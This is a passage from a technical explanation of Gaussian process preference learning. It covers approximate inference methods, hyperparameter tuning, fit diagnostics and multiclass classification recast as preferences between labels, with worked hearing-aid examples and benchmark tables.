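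To predict a comparison between $r$ and $s$ we also need the uncertainty about their utilities. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between the $n$ training items and the two test items, and $\Sigma_0$ the prior covariance matrix of the test items. Their posterior covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma^* = \Sigma_0 - K^{\top}\Lambda\,(I+\Sigma\Lambda)^{-1}K.$$

Chu and Ghahramani wrote this formula with the inverse of $\Lambda$, which does not exist because every row of $\Lambda$ sums to zero. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* avoids the problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal, and the form above does not need the inverse.

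Averaging the probit likelihood over the Gaussian posterior gives the prediction:

$$P(r \succ s \mid \text{answers}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sigma_*}\right), \qquad \sigma_*^2 = 2\sigma^2 + \Sigma^*_{rr}+\Sigma^*_{ss}-2\,\Sigma^*_{rs}.$$

The term $2\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answer we are predicting, and the rest is the remaining uncertainty about the utility gap. More uncertainty moves the probability towards ½ but never changes which item the model predicts will be preferred.

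In the example, $\sigma_*^2$ for $a$ against $b$ is 2.06, so the Laplace approximation gives a probability of $\Phi(0.765/\sqrt{2.06}) = 0.703$ that $a$ wins again. The exact probability is 0.732. For $c$ against $b$, the approximation gives 0.677, and the exact probability is 0.705.

The probability that $a$ has the higher utility is 0.804 exactly. It is larger than the probability that the wearer picks $a$ again because it leaves out the noise in the next answer. Someone choosing a setting for the wearer should use the probability that $a$ has the higher utility, and someone checking the model against recorded answers should use the probability that the wearer picks $a$.

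### Expectation propagation

The Laplace approximation uses only the height and curvature of the posterior at its peak, so it does not account for the greater probability on one side of the peak. Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, matches means and variances instead. It replaces the factor $\Phi(z_t)$ for each answer with a Gaussian-shaped function of the utility gap and adjusts these functions one at a time.

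To update answer $t$, the algorithm removes that answer's stand-in from the current approximation. Suppose the gap between the two items now has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The algorithm multiplies this Gaussian by the true factor $\Phi(z_t)$ and calculates the mean and variance of the lopsided result, for which there are exact formulas:

$$\text{mean} = \mu + \frac{v\,\rho}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}}, \qquad \text{variance} = v - \frac{v^2\rho\,(\rho+z)}{2\sigma^2+v}, \qquad z=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}},\quad \rho=\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

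It then chooses a new stand-in that gives the approximation this mean and variance, and moves on to the next answer. Each update depends on the other stand-ins, so the method keeps cycling through the answers until the stand-ins stop changing.

With only one answer, a single update is enough. Starting from $\mu = 0$ and $v = 2$, the update gives the gap between $a$ and $b$ a mean of 0.921 and a variance of 1.151, both exact. The predicted probability that $a$ wins again is 0.735, slightly off the true value of 0.732 because the symmetric approximation misses the asymmetry of the true posterior. With several answers, the means and variances are approximate too.

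### Sampling the exact posterior

The exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, the skewed relative of the Gaussian process mentioned earlier. Benavoli and two co-authors proved this in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020).

The noisy gaps show why. Stack the noisy gaps for all $m$ answers, each taken as winner minus loser, in a vector $\mathbf h$. Before anyone answers, $\mathbf h$ and the utilities are jointly Gaussian. The recorded answers amount to the statement that every entry of $\mathbf h$ is positive, so the posterior is a Gaussian distribution conditioned on $m$ inequalities. Let $W$ be the matrix with one row per answer, containing $+1$ for the winner, $-1$ for the loser and 0 elsewhere. Then $\mathbf h$ has covariance $C = W\Sigma W^{\top}+2\sigma^2 I$, and we can draw from the posterior in two stages:

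1. Draw $\mathbf h$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C$, restricted to vectors whose entries are all positive.
2. Treat these noisy gaps as if the wearer had reported them as numbers. The utilities are then Gaussian, with mean $\Sigma W^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf h$ and covariance $\Sigma-\Sigma W^{\top}C^{-1}W\Sigma$. Draw from that Gaussian.

To predict a comparison, we average its probit probability over the sampled utility functions. The first stage is harder, because drawing vectors from the full Gaussian and discarding those that violate the inequalities would take far too long. With 60 answers, fewer than one vector in a billion could easily remain. Benavoli uses linear elliptical slice sampling, which draws a new vector from the unrestricted Gaussian, forms an ellipse through it and the current vector, calculates which part of the ellipse satisfies all the inequalities, and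 picks a random point there. Every draw is usable, although successive draws are correlated. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) reports that Gibbs sampling, an older technique that redraws one noisy gap at a time while holding the others fixed, is efficient in practice.

Samples of $\mathbf h$ don't depend on which items we want to predict, so we can reuse one set for every new comparison. But $C$ has a row for each answer, while the matrix in the Laplace approximation has one for each item. With 1,000 answers about 100 settings, $C$ is 1,000 × 1,000 and the Laplace matrix is 100 × 100.

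### When the choice of method matters

In the example so far, the Laplace predictions are about three percentage points too low, which would rarely affect a decision. The error grows as the noise shrinks. This table gives the same example with $\sigma^2 = \tfrac12$ and with $\sigma = 0.1$, a wearer who is almost perfectly consistent:

| | Exact | Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
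| $\sigma^2=\tfrac12$: centre of the gap | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| $\sigma^2=\tfrac12$: $a$ wins again | 0.732 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| $\sigma=0.1$: centre of the gap | 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| $\sigma=0.1$: $a$ wins again | 0.955 | 0.725 | 0.901 |

When answers are almost free of noise, one win for $a$ rules out nearly all negative gaps and barely distinguishes between positive ones. The posterior is then close to half a bell curve, with a peak just above zero and a much higher mean. Laplace's method puts the mean of its Gaussian at the peak, which is too low. Expectation propagation gets the mean right, but its symmetric curve still gives too much probability to negative gaps, so it underestimates the chance that $a$ wins again.

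The error at the training items also affects the rest of the function. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* proves that the kernel carries the distance between mean and peak at the training items into the estimated slope and curvature of the utility function. The same argument applies to the utilities themselves. In the example, Laplace underestimates $f(a)$ by 0.078, so it underestimates $f(c)$ by 0.8 times that amount.

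Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, compared all three methods on simulated data. In one test, they learned a curve from 45 comparisons between 25 points, using the same hyperparameters for each method. The true posterior was strongly skewed, and neither approximation matched it well. They found that the Laplace approximation generally underestimated the uncertainty, while expectation propagation generally overestimated it.

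They also used the methods to search for the maximum of six test functions with one to six inputs, with 20 runs per function and 100 comparisons per run. The exact posterior gave better results than either approximation on every function. Each method tuned its own hyperparameters, so some of the advantage may have come from better tuning rather than better predictions. The three methods performed more alike when every fourth query returned a number instead of a comparison, as expected, because their posteriors are identical when all the data are numerical.

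For ordinary two-class classification, Benavoli and his co-authors cite a thorough 2008 comparison by Hannes Nickisch and Carl Rasmussen, who concluded that expectation propagation was always the most accurate method, and the one to use unless its slightly longer running time was unacceptable. This result is relevant here because the preference kernel turns comparisons into a classification problem. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) gives a classification example in which the Laplace approximation puts too much probability on positive values of the function.

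Laplace is still the standard choice. *DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree that people can read, uses it for its computational simplicity. In the benchmarks in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a search method based on the skew posterior took about 7,500 seconds on a problem with 32 inputs, while a widely used one based on Laplace took about 700. The two methods also choose their questions differently, so the approximation accounts for only part of the gap. In a classification test by Benavoli and colleagues, Laplace was the fastest method throughout, but drawing about 3,000 samples took less time than expectation propagation when there were more than 2,200 data points.

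For a hearing-aid wearer with 60 answers, the matrices are small, so any of the methods is practical. The Laplace approximation is usually good enough if the clinic only wants to rank the settings, but sampling is worth the extra time if it also wants to know how sure it can be that one setting is better, or to use the model's uncertainty to choose the next question.

### Tuning the hyperparameters

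So far the length-scale and the noise level have been fixed. The usual way to choose them is to maximise the evidence, the probability of all the recorded answers after averaging over the utilities. Collecting the hyperparameters in $\theta$,

$$P(\text{answers}\mid\theta) = \int P(\text{answers}\mid\mathbf f,\theta)\;p(\mathbf f\mid\theta)\,d\mathbf f .$$

The evidence is higher for hyperparameters that made the observed answers more probable beforehand. If the wearer prefers $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $b$, the evidence is 0.352 when $a$ and $c$ have a covariance of 0.8 and 0.304 when they are unrelated. If the wearer prefers $a$ to $b$ but $b$ to $c$, the evidence is lower for the related settings (0.148) than for the unrelated ones (0.196). Over many answers, these differences multiply and favour a length-scale that matches how quickly the wearer's liking changes from one setting to another.

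The Laplace approximation gives the evidence as a by-product:

$$P(\text{answers}\mid\theta) \approx \exp\!\big(-S(\hat{\mathbf f})\big)\;\big|I+\Sigma\Lambda\big|^{-1/2}.$$

The first factor is large when some plausible utility function fits the answers well. The determinant penalises models that achieve this fit only by narrowing down the utilities a great deal. A very short length-scale lets every setting have its own utility and can fit almost anything, but it incurs a heavy penalty. We can therefore use the evidence to compare hyperparameter values without holding out any answers for validation.

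For the single answer "$a$ rather than $b$", the formula gives 0.490. The exact value is 0.5 for any single answer, because a prior with mean zero favours neither item. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the exact value is still 0.5 but the formula gives 0.372. The Laplace evidence can therefore be biased against low noise even when the answers contain no information about the noise level.

Chu and Ghahramani maximised the logarithm of the evidence using formulas they derived for its gradient. They worked with the logarithms of the hyperparameters, which keeps the hyperparameters positive. Each step requires finding $\hat{\mathbf f}$ again, because the peak moves when the hyperparameters change. It also requires computing a determinant, which takes time proportional to $n^3$, though inducing points reduce this time for very large numbers of items. They started from $\sigma = 1$ and a length-scale of $\sqrt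 d$ for $d$ features. If the features are standardised to variance 1, that length-scale gives two typical items a prior correlation of about 0.37, whatever the number of features.

Under the skew Gaussian process, the exact evidence is the probability that all $m$ noisy gaps are positive. Standard numerical methods can calculate it for up to a few hundred answers. For larger problems, Benavoli and colleagues split the answers at random into $B$ batches of about 70 and used a lower bound on the evidence, the sum of the batches' evidences minus $B - 1$. For comparisons, no batch can have an evidence above ½, so this bound is never above zero and is useless as an estimate of the evidence. Maximising it is still a reasonable way to find hyperparameters that suit the average batch. Benavoli's later tutorial more simply uses the Laplace approximation to choose the hyperparameters and sampling to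 make the predictions.

Maximising the evidence is unreliable when there are few answers, because it can select an extreme noise level that they don't justify. Suppose a wearer compares $a$ and $b$ twice and picks $a$ both times. The evidence is 0.366 at $\sigma^2=\tfrac12$ and rises towards 0.5 as the noise shrinks to zero, so maximising it favours a model in which the wearer never makes a mistake. If the wearer instead picks $a$ once and $b$ once, the evidence rises as the noise increases without limit, which favours a model in which the answers are pure chance.

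A more cautious approach is to average the predictions over many plausible hyperparameters. Chu and Ghahramani judged in 2005 that this took too much computation, but it is often practical now for a single user. Other options are to put a prior on the hyperparameters or to fix them. In an experiment where the algorithm had to avoid unsafe inputs, Benavoli and colleagues fixed the kernel's hyperparameters in advance, because tuning them to maximize the evidence can produce badly calibrated uncertainty.

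### The first tests

Chu and Ghahramani also used the five datasets from their length-scale comparison to test their method against a support vector machine (a large-margin classifier) trained on pairs. Each item in the original data had a numerical value, such as the age of an abalone or the performance of a computer processor, and the item with the higher value counted as the winner. For each dataset they drew between 100 and 1,000 pairs at random for training and 20,000 for testing, and they repeated the draw 20 times. Both methods used a Gaussian kernel with a single length-scale.

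| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Error, support vector machine | Error, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01% | 14.43% |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37% | 17.78% |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31% | 12.12% |
| BostonHouse | 700 | 13 | 13.30% | 12.85% |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76% | 17.29% |

The Gaussian process had a lower error rate than the support vector machine on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. It also needed no validation data, because the researchers chose its settings by following the gradient of the evidence. They tuned the support vector machine by cross-validation over 130 combinations of settings, with five training runs for each.

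The accuracy is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. All the answers came from true scores, so a utility function existed by construction and no answer contradicted another. Real people are less consistent. The error rate also measures only how often the model favoured the wrong item, which depends on the estimated utilities and not on their uncertainty. A model could do well on this test and still give badly wrong probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether the Laplace approximation is good enough.

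The second test used medical documents. Experts had graded 99 of them as definitely relevant to the query, 59 as possibly relevant and 43 as irrelevant, which gives 12,635 pairs with different grades. As in the first test, the grades guaranteed that a consistent ranking existed. The two methods were about equally accurate on the pairs left out of the training data, but the Gaussian process was faster. The timings covered a single fit of each model, not the whole tuning process.

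### Signs of a bad fit

The most direct check is to hold back some answers and compare them with the model's predictions. Among comparisons where the model gives one item a 90% chance, that item should win about nine times in ten. If it wins only seven times in ten, the model is overconfident. Sixty answers are too few to check this at each probability level, but one can average $-\ln p$ over the held-back answers, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69, and a useful model should score less. A single answer that the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the total, so this score reveals overconfidence that an error rate would miss.

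If the test pairs contain settings that also appear in the training pairs, the model can do well by learning which settings usually win. Holding back from training every comparison that involves certain settings is a better test of whether the kernel generalises to new settings.

A common cause of overconfidence is an estimated $\sigma$ close to zero, which can easily happen when the wearer has answered few questions without contradicting themselves. Another is noise in the items themselves, as in the simulated temperature comparisons where the probit model's error bars were far too narrow.

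Extreme length-scales are another warning sign. If the length-scale is much shorter than the distance between neighbouring settings, the model treats their utilities as unrelated and learns nothing about settings the wearer has not heard. If it is very long, the utilities of all the settings are almost equal under the prior, and the gaps between them behave like those of a linear function of the features. Doubling the length-scale while halving $\sigma$ then leaves the predictions almost unchanged, so an optimiser can keep increasing one and decreasing the other indefinitely. A very long length-scale may be harmless, since it can simply mean that a linear utility fits the answers. Refitting with a linear kernel is a quick way to check.

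The guarantee of a single minimum applies to the utilities when the hyperparameters are fixed, but the evidence can have several peaks as the hyperparameters vary. Irregular answers might come from a wearer whose liking changes sharply between neighbouring settings and who answers carefully, or from one whose liking changes slowly and who answers carelessly. Each explanation can have its own peak, and an optimiser will find whichever is nearer to its starting point. Chu and Ghahramani advise trying several starting points and keeping the model with the highest evidence. If two peaks are almost equally high but lead to different predictions, the answers so far don't determine which peak to prefer. It is then safer to average the predictions, or to ask the wearer some of the same questions again, which measures the noise most directly.

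Sensitivity to hyperparameters remains a practical problem. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compared search methods with known and learned hyperparameters, and found that some, including the widely used one, were sensitive to the change.

### Software

Existing software implements these methods. BoTorch, a Python library for optimising functions that are expensive to evaluate, includes the pairwise model with the Laplace approximation and methods for choosing the next comparison. Benavoli's tutorial comes with prefGP, a Python library that covers the consistent, probit and just-noticeable-difference models and several others, and samples from the exact posterior where possible. An earlier package, SkewGP, also handles mixtures of comparisons and numerical data. GPy, an older general-purpose library, offers both Laplace and expectation propagation. Benavoli and colleagues used it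 for their comparisons, running expectation propagation as a classification problem with the preference kernel.

Programs define the noise level differently. Chu and Ghahramani divide the utility gap by $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, while the probit model in Benavoli's tutorial divides it by $\sigma$, so the same wearer's $\sigma$ is about 1.4 times as large in the tutorial's model. Anyone copying a value of $\sigma$ between programs or papers should check the formula first.

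## Multiclass classification as a preference between labels

Suppose an editor files a news story about the Olympics under "sports" rather than "politics", "weather" or "business". A classifier would normally treat this as one observation, that the story belongs to the class "sports". Chu and Ghahramani treat it as three pairwise comparisons, in which "sports" is preferred to each of the other labels for this story. The model for comparing items needs only small changes to learn from these label preferences.

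With $L$ labels, each classified item gives $L-1$ comparisons, each between the correct label and a wrong one. If an editor labels a story neither "politics" nor "weather", that choice doesn't show which of the two would have suited it better, so the data contain no comparison between two wrong labels.

### Preference graphs

The comparisons for one item form a preference graph. It has a node for each label and an arrow for each comparison, pointing from the preferred label to the other one. Different kinds of data give graphs of different shapes. With five labels, the main ones are:

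- **Classification.** If label 3 is correct, arrows run from 3 to each of 1, 2, 4 and 5.
- **Ordinal scale.** If the labels are grades from 1 to 5 and the correct grade is 3, arrows run outwards from 3 to 2 to 1, and from 3 to 4 to 5. A grade is worse the further it is from the correct one.
- **Hierarchy.** For a story about Olympic swimming, "swimming" beats "football" and "tennis", and each of those beats "politics" and "weather". The graph has three levels and six arrows, and it records that some mistakes are worse than others.
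- **Full ranking.** Every pair of labels has an arrow, which makes $L(L-1)/2 = 10$.

Each item can have its own graph, so incomplete data cause no difficulty. In an example from Benavoli, Alice ranks brownies, fruit cake and ice cream on different days of the year. Each day is an item, and on some days she compares only two of the desserts.

### Constraint classification

The idea of turning classes into comparisons is older than the Gaussian process version. Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak (2002), in *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking*, developed it for linear classifiers. They gave each label $a$ a list of weights $\mathbf w_a$, one for each feature, so that the label's utility for an item with features $\mathbf x$ is $\mathbf w_a\cdot\mathbf x$. Preferring label $a$ to label $b$ then means that

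$$(\mathbf w_a-\mathbf w_b)\cdot\mathbf x > 0.$$

A change of inputs that goes back to 1965 lets any two-class method learn such weights for all $L$ labels together. The labels' weights are placed end to end in one long vector. Each comparison becomes an equally long input with $\mathbf x$ in the block for $a$, $-\mathbf x$ in the block for $b$ and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of the two vectors is the utility gap between $a$ and $b$, so this input is a positive training example. Reversing all its signs gives a negative example.

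The usual alternative was one-versus-all, which trains a separate classifier for each label to tell that label's items from all the others. This can fail on easy problems. Suppose a hearing-aid wearer describes volumes below 1 as too quiet, volumes between 1 and 2 as comfortable and higher volumes as too loud. No single cut-off separates the comfortable volumes from the rest, so a linear one-versus-all classifier for "comfortable" cannot work. But three linear utilities reproduce the wearer's descriptions: 0 for "too quiet", $v-1$ for "comfortable" and $2v-3$ for "too loud", where $v$ is the volume. Each utility is the highest of the three over its own label's range.

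Har-Peled and colleagues compared the two approaches using the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Constraint classification had lower error on their benchmark problems. On preliminary language tasks, such as labelling words by part of speech, they found no significant difference and could not explain why.

### One Gaussian process per label

Chu and Ghahramani replaced the linear utilities with Gaussian processes. Each label $a$ has its own utility function $f_a$, which gives the label's utility for any item. The prior treats these functions as independent, and the likelihood multiplies one probit term for every arrow in every item's graph:

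$$P(\text{graphs}\mid f)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{a\succ b\text{ for item }i}\Phi\!\left(\frac{f_a(x_i)-f_b(x_i)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

We can also view the model as treating each combination of an item and a label as a single item. "This story, filed under sports" is then compared with "this story, filed under politics". The kernel for two combinations is the ordinary kernel for their items if the labels are the same, and zero if they differ. The Laplace approximation and the formula for the evidence are unchanged.

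Computation time is a larger problem. With $n$ items and $L$ labels there are $nL$ unknown utilities, so the matrices have $nL$ rows. For 300 images of handwritten digits, that is 3,000 rows instead of 300, and a direct computation takes about 1,000 times as long. Chu and Ghahramani limited the number of hyperparameters by using the same kernel settings for all the labels.

The model ranks the labels by the posterior mean of their utilities for the new item and predicts the top one. With two labels, this is always the one more likely to have the higher utility, but with three or more, the top-ranked label may not be the most likely to have the highest utility, because some utilities can be more uncertain than others. Suppose label A's utility is known to be 0.1, while those of B and C are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A has the highest mean but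 only a 29% chance of having the highest utility, while B and C have a 35% chance each.

Preferences between labels leave more undetermined than comparisons between items do. When a wearer compares settings, adding one constant to all the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged. With labels, a different constant can be added for each item, because every comparison is between labels for the same item. If "sports" has a utility of 2 for one story and 1 for another, it does not follow that it suits the first story better. *TACC* (2026), a paper on Gaussian process models of cause and effect, proves that under the softmax likelihood described below, the data leave exactly one direction per item undetermined, and only the prior makes the posterior's maximum unique.

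### Why the class probabilities don't add up to one

If three labels have equal utility for an item, independent noise in each comparison gives each label a ¼ chance of beating both others, as with the three equal hearing-aid settings earlier. The three class probabilities therefore add up to ¾.

The missing quarter is the probability of circular answers. The model draws new noise for each comparison, so the three comparisons behave like three coin tosses. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are circular, with 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, or the reverse. No label then beats both of the others, so the item has no class. With ten equally good labels, some label beats all nine others only 2% of the time, so 98% of the probability is missing.

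Circular answers are possible when someone really compares the labels two at a time. An editor who files a story under "sports" has made just one decision, and every decision of that kind produces a class. A better description is the multinomial probit model, in which each label gets one noise value for the item and keeps it in every comparison. The label with the highest noisy utility wins, and its probability is

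$$P(\text{class } c\mid f)=\int \phi(t)\prod_{j\ne c}\Phi\!\left(t+\frac{f_c-f_j}{\sigma}\right)dt,$$

where $t$ is the noise of label $c$ divided by $\sigma$. A lucky noise value now helps label $c$ against all its rivals at once. For three equal labels the integral is ⅓, as it should be, and for any utilities the class probabilities add up to one. However, *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) points out that the probabilities generally have no closed formula, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that fitting the model requires numerical approximation.

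Once the utilities are known, the label with the highest utility is the most probable winner, whether each comparison has fresh noise or each label keeps one value. The choice between these two assumptions does change the probabilities, so it matters to anyone who needs them, such as an editor who wants to check by hand every story whose best label has less than a 90% chance of being right.

### Softmax

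The most common model of class probabilities is the softmax function,

$$P(\text{class } c\mid f)=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{-(f_c-f_j)}}.$$

The softmax follows from the same model as the multinomial probit, with one noise value per label, if the noise is Gumbel instead of Gaussian. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) derives it for a person choosing one of $K$ options. The formula is popular mainly because Gumbel noise makes the integral easy to solve.

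Softmax also shows exactly what the product of comparisons gets wrong. With logistic terms in place of probit ones, the product is

$$\prod_{j\neq c}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_c-f_j)}}.$$

Multiplying out the product's denominators gives every term in the softmax denominator plus some extra positive terms. For three labels with equal scores, the softmax denominator is 3 and the product's denominator is 4. The product is therefore never larger than the softmax probability, and *One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities* (2016) proposed it as a lower bound that is fast to compute for problems with very many classes.

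The same paper proves that if the utilities are free to take any values, maximising the product leads to the same utilities as maximising the softmax likelihood. This is because the product fits every pair of labels correctly. Suppose that, among many similar items, 60% belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. Class 1 accounts for two thirds of the items in classes 1 and 2, so the best gap between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is the one for which the logistic function equals ⅔. The same reasoning gives the gaps for the other pairs, and all three gaps are consistent with each other.

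So the utilities can be right even though the product's probabilities are wrong. Simply rescaling the product to add up to one does not repair them:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Product of comparisons | 57% | 25% | 4% | 86% |
| Product, rescaled | 67% | 29% | 4% | 100% |
| Softmax of the same utilities | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

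The rescaled product is overconfident, so class probabilities for a model fitted with logistic comparisons should be computed by applying softmax to the fitted utilities. Softmax should also be used with probit terms, although the match is then only approximate.

Even after this correction, the product treats the $L-1$ comparisons from one classified item as separate evidence, although they all come from one decision. When the labels are about equally likely, the logarithm of the product has on average $L/2$ times the curvature of the logarithm of softmax. With three labels, the posterior then narrows as though there were 1.5 times as many items, and with ten labels, as though there were five times as many. The estimated utilities may be good even though their error bars are too small. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian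 Processes*, cite earlier work that found overly narrow posteriors in models of this kind.

### Rankings of labels

When people rank several labels, the noise again needs care. Benavoli's tutorial describes three models, all with an independent Gaussian process for each label:

| Model | Noise | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | One Gaussian value per label, kept for the whole ranking | Rankings |
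| Plackett-Luce | One Gumbel value per label, kept for the whole ranking | Rankings |
| Paired comparison | Fresh Gaussian values for every comparison | Separate comparisons |

Chu and Ghahramani proposed the paired-comparison model. For labels, as for items, it suits only independent comparisons. If Alice ranks brownies above fruit cake and fruit cake above ice cream in a single ranking, she has also ranked brownies above ice cream. Under the model, the first two preferences do not guarantee the third, because fruit cake has different noise in each comparison.

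The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. Alice picks her favourite dessert, then her favourite from those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is a softmax over the utilities of the remaining desserts. If three desserts have utilities 1, 0 and 0, the first is ranked top with probability 0.58. The other two are equally likely to come second, so each of the two rankings with the first dessert on top has probability 0.29. The probabilities of all six possible rankings add up to one. If Alice names only her favourite, the model has only the first choice and reduces to ordinary softmax classification.

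Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing one label over another do not depend on which other labels are available. Thurstone's model does not assume this. John Yellott proved in 1977 that if the noise values are independent and differ between labels only in their means, Thurstone's construction gives the Plackett-Luce model only when the noise is Gumbel.

In the tutorial's simulation, Alice ranked the three desserts on 50 random days. Both ranking models' average estimates of her utilities were in the correct order throughout the year. For day 90, Thurstone's model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred fruit cake to brownies, but close to one half that she preferred brownies to ice cream.

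### Ordinal scales need only one function

A preference graph can represent grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good", but Chu and Ghahramani acknowledge that another model seems more natural for them. They had developed it in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005). It has a single utility function for all the grades and a series of thresholds $b_1<b_2<\dots<b_{L-1}$ that divide its range into intervals. An item gets grade $k$ when its noisy utility falls in the $k$th interval:

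$$P(\text{grade } k\mid f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_k-f(x)}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{k-1}-f(x)}{\sigma}\right),$$

with $b_0=-\infty$ and $b_L=\infty$. For example, take thresholds at 0 and 1 and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. A hearing-aid setting with utility 0.5 is "fair" with probability 0.68, and "poor" or "good" with probability 0.16 each. The intervals cover every possible value, so the probabilities always add up to one.

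This model builds in the order of the grades. A prior with a separate function for each grade does not encode that order, so it makes all 120 rankings of five grades equally likely for a given item. Only 16 of these make sense, in that grades get steadily worse on each side of the best one. The others include "5 is best, then 1, then 3". A model with separate functions has to learn from the data to avoid such rankings, and may still predict them for unfamiliar items. The arrows don't prevent them either. For three grades of equal utility, the ordinal graph again gives each grade a probability of ¼, and the remaining ¼ is the probability that the middle grade loses to both its neighbours.

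The threshold model also needs less computation, since it has one unknown utility per item instead of one for each grade of each item. With five grades, a direct computation is about 125 times faster. A separate function for each label makes sense only when the labels have no single order, or when the order differs between items.

### The 2005 classification tests

Chu and Ghahramani tested their model on five classification datasets from Wu, Lin and Weng's *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling* (2004). Each dataset had 20 random splits, with 300 training items and 500 test items. They compared the model with constraint classification using a support vector machine, and with Wu, Lin and Weng's published results for pairwise coupling. Pairwise coupling trains a support vector machine for every pair of classes, using only the items in those two classes,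 and combines the outputs.

The table gives the percentage of test items that each method put in the wrong class:

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Gaussian process | Constraint classification | Pairwise coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 3 | 180 | 10.67 | 10.85 | 10.47 |
| Waveform | 3 | 21 | 15.22 | 16.76 | 16.23 |
| Satimage | 6 | 36 | 15.21 | 14.23 | 14.12 |
| Segment | 7 | 19 | 6.21 | 6.98 | 6.21 |
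| USPS | 10 | 256 | 12.13 | 13.30 | 11.57 |

The Gaussian process made fewer errors than constraint classification on four of the five datasets and more on Satimage. Compared with pairwise coupling, it made fewer errors on Waveform, tied on Segment and made more on the other three.

The comparison with pairwise coupling also depends on the version used. The quoted figures come from combining the raw outputs of the support vector machines. Wu, Lin and Weng also reported a version that first turned each output into a probability. Its error rates, in the order of the table, were 10.47%, 15.11%, 14.45%, 6.03% and 11.08%, each lower than the Gaussian process's rate on the same dataset. Most of the differences are small, but there is no reason in these results to prefer the Gaussian process if the only aim is to pick the right class.

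The Gaussian process did better on preference errors, the percentage of individual comparisons between the correct label and a wrong one that a method got wrong:

| Dataset | Gaussian process | Constraint classification |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Waveform | 7.62 | 8.39 |
| Satimage | 4.03 | 4.84 |
| Segment | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| USPS | 2.82 | 3.20 |

The Gaussian process had the lower preference error rate on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Waveform and USPS. On Satimage, it made more label errors than constraint classification but fewer preference errors. Each Satimage test item has five comparisons, so the Gaussian process's preference error rate of 4.03% means about 0.20 wrong comparisons per item. It misclassified 15.21% of items, so when it made a mistake, it placed an average of 1.3 wrong labels above the correct one, compared with 1.7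 for constraint classification. Its smaller ranking errors are an advantage if a person will choose from a shortlist of the top two or three labels.

Neither measure tests the class probabilities, so these experiments could not reveal the problems with the product likelihood.

### The label-ranking simulation

The last test used complete rankings. An agent is uncertain which of ten states the world is in and has to rank between 2 and 10 possible actions. If state $j$ has probability $p_j$ and action $a$ has utility $U_{aj}$ in that state, the action's expected utility is

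$$E(a)=\sum_{j=1}^{10}p_j\,U_{aj}.$$

Chu and Ghahramani drew the utilities at random between 0 and 1 and generated 50 random sets of state probabilities as training items. For each item, they gave the learner the state probabilities and the correct order of all the actions, but not the utilities. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each number of actions.

The Gaussian process predicted the rankings of new items clearly better than constraint classification did, especially when there were many actions. The researchers suggested that constraint classification performs worse because of its enlarged inputs. With ten actions, it learns from 4,500 artificial examples with 100 features each, whereas the Gaussian process has 500 unknown utilities to estimate.

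The simulation suited both methods. Their linear kernel can represent expected utility exactly, because expected utility is a weighted sum of the state probabilities. The rankings, like the comparisons in the earlier tests, also contained no mistakes.

### How Gaussian process classification works today

Most current methods keep one function per class but do not break each label into comparisons. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) describes softmax as the standard choice. Variational inference, a common way to fit the softmax model, searches for the Gaussian closest to the posterior and can use inducing points to handle large datasets.

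A popular alternative turns the labels into numbers and uses ordinary regression. In the Dirichlet-based method of Milios and colleagues (2018), each class has a target for the logarithm of its unscaled probability. With a typical setting, the observed class gets a target of −0.3 with a noise variance of 0.7, and every other class gets −6.9 with a noise variance of 4.6. The variance is larger for the other classes because one label is weak evidence that they are impossible. Because the noise is Gaussian, the posterior has an exact formula, and each class becomes a separate problem with $n$ rows. For ten classes, this takes about a hundredth as long as a direct computation with $10n$ rows. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses this method for its classification experiments.

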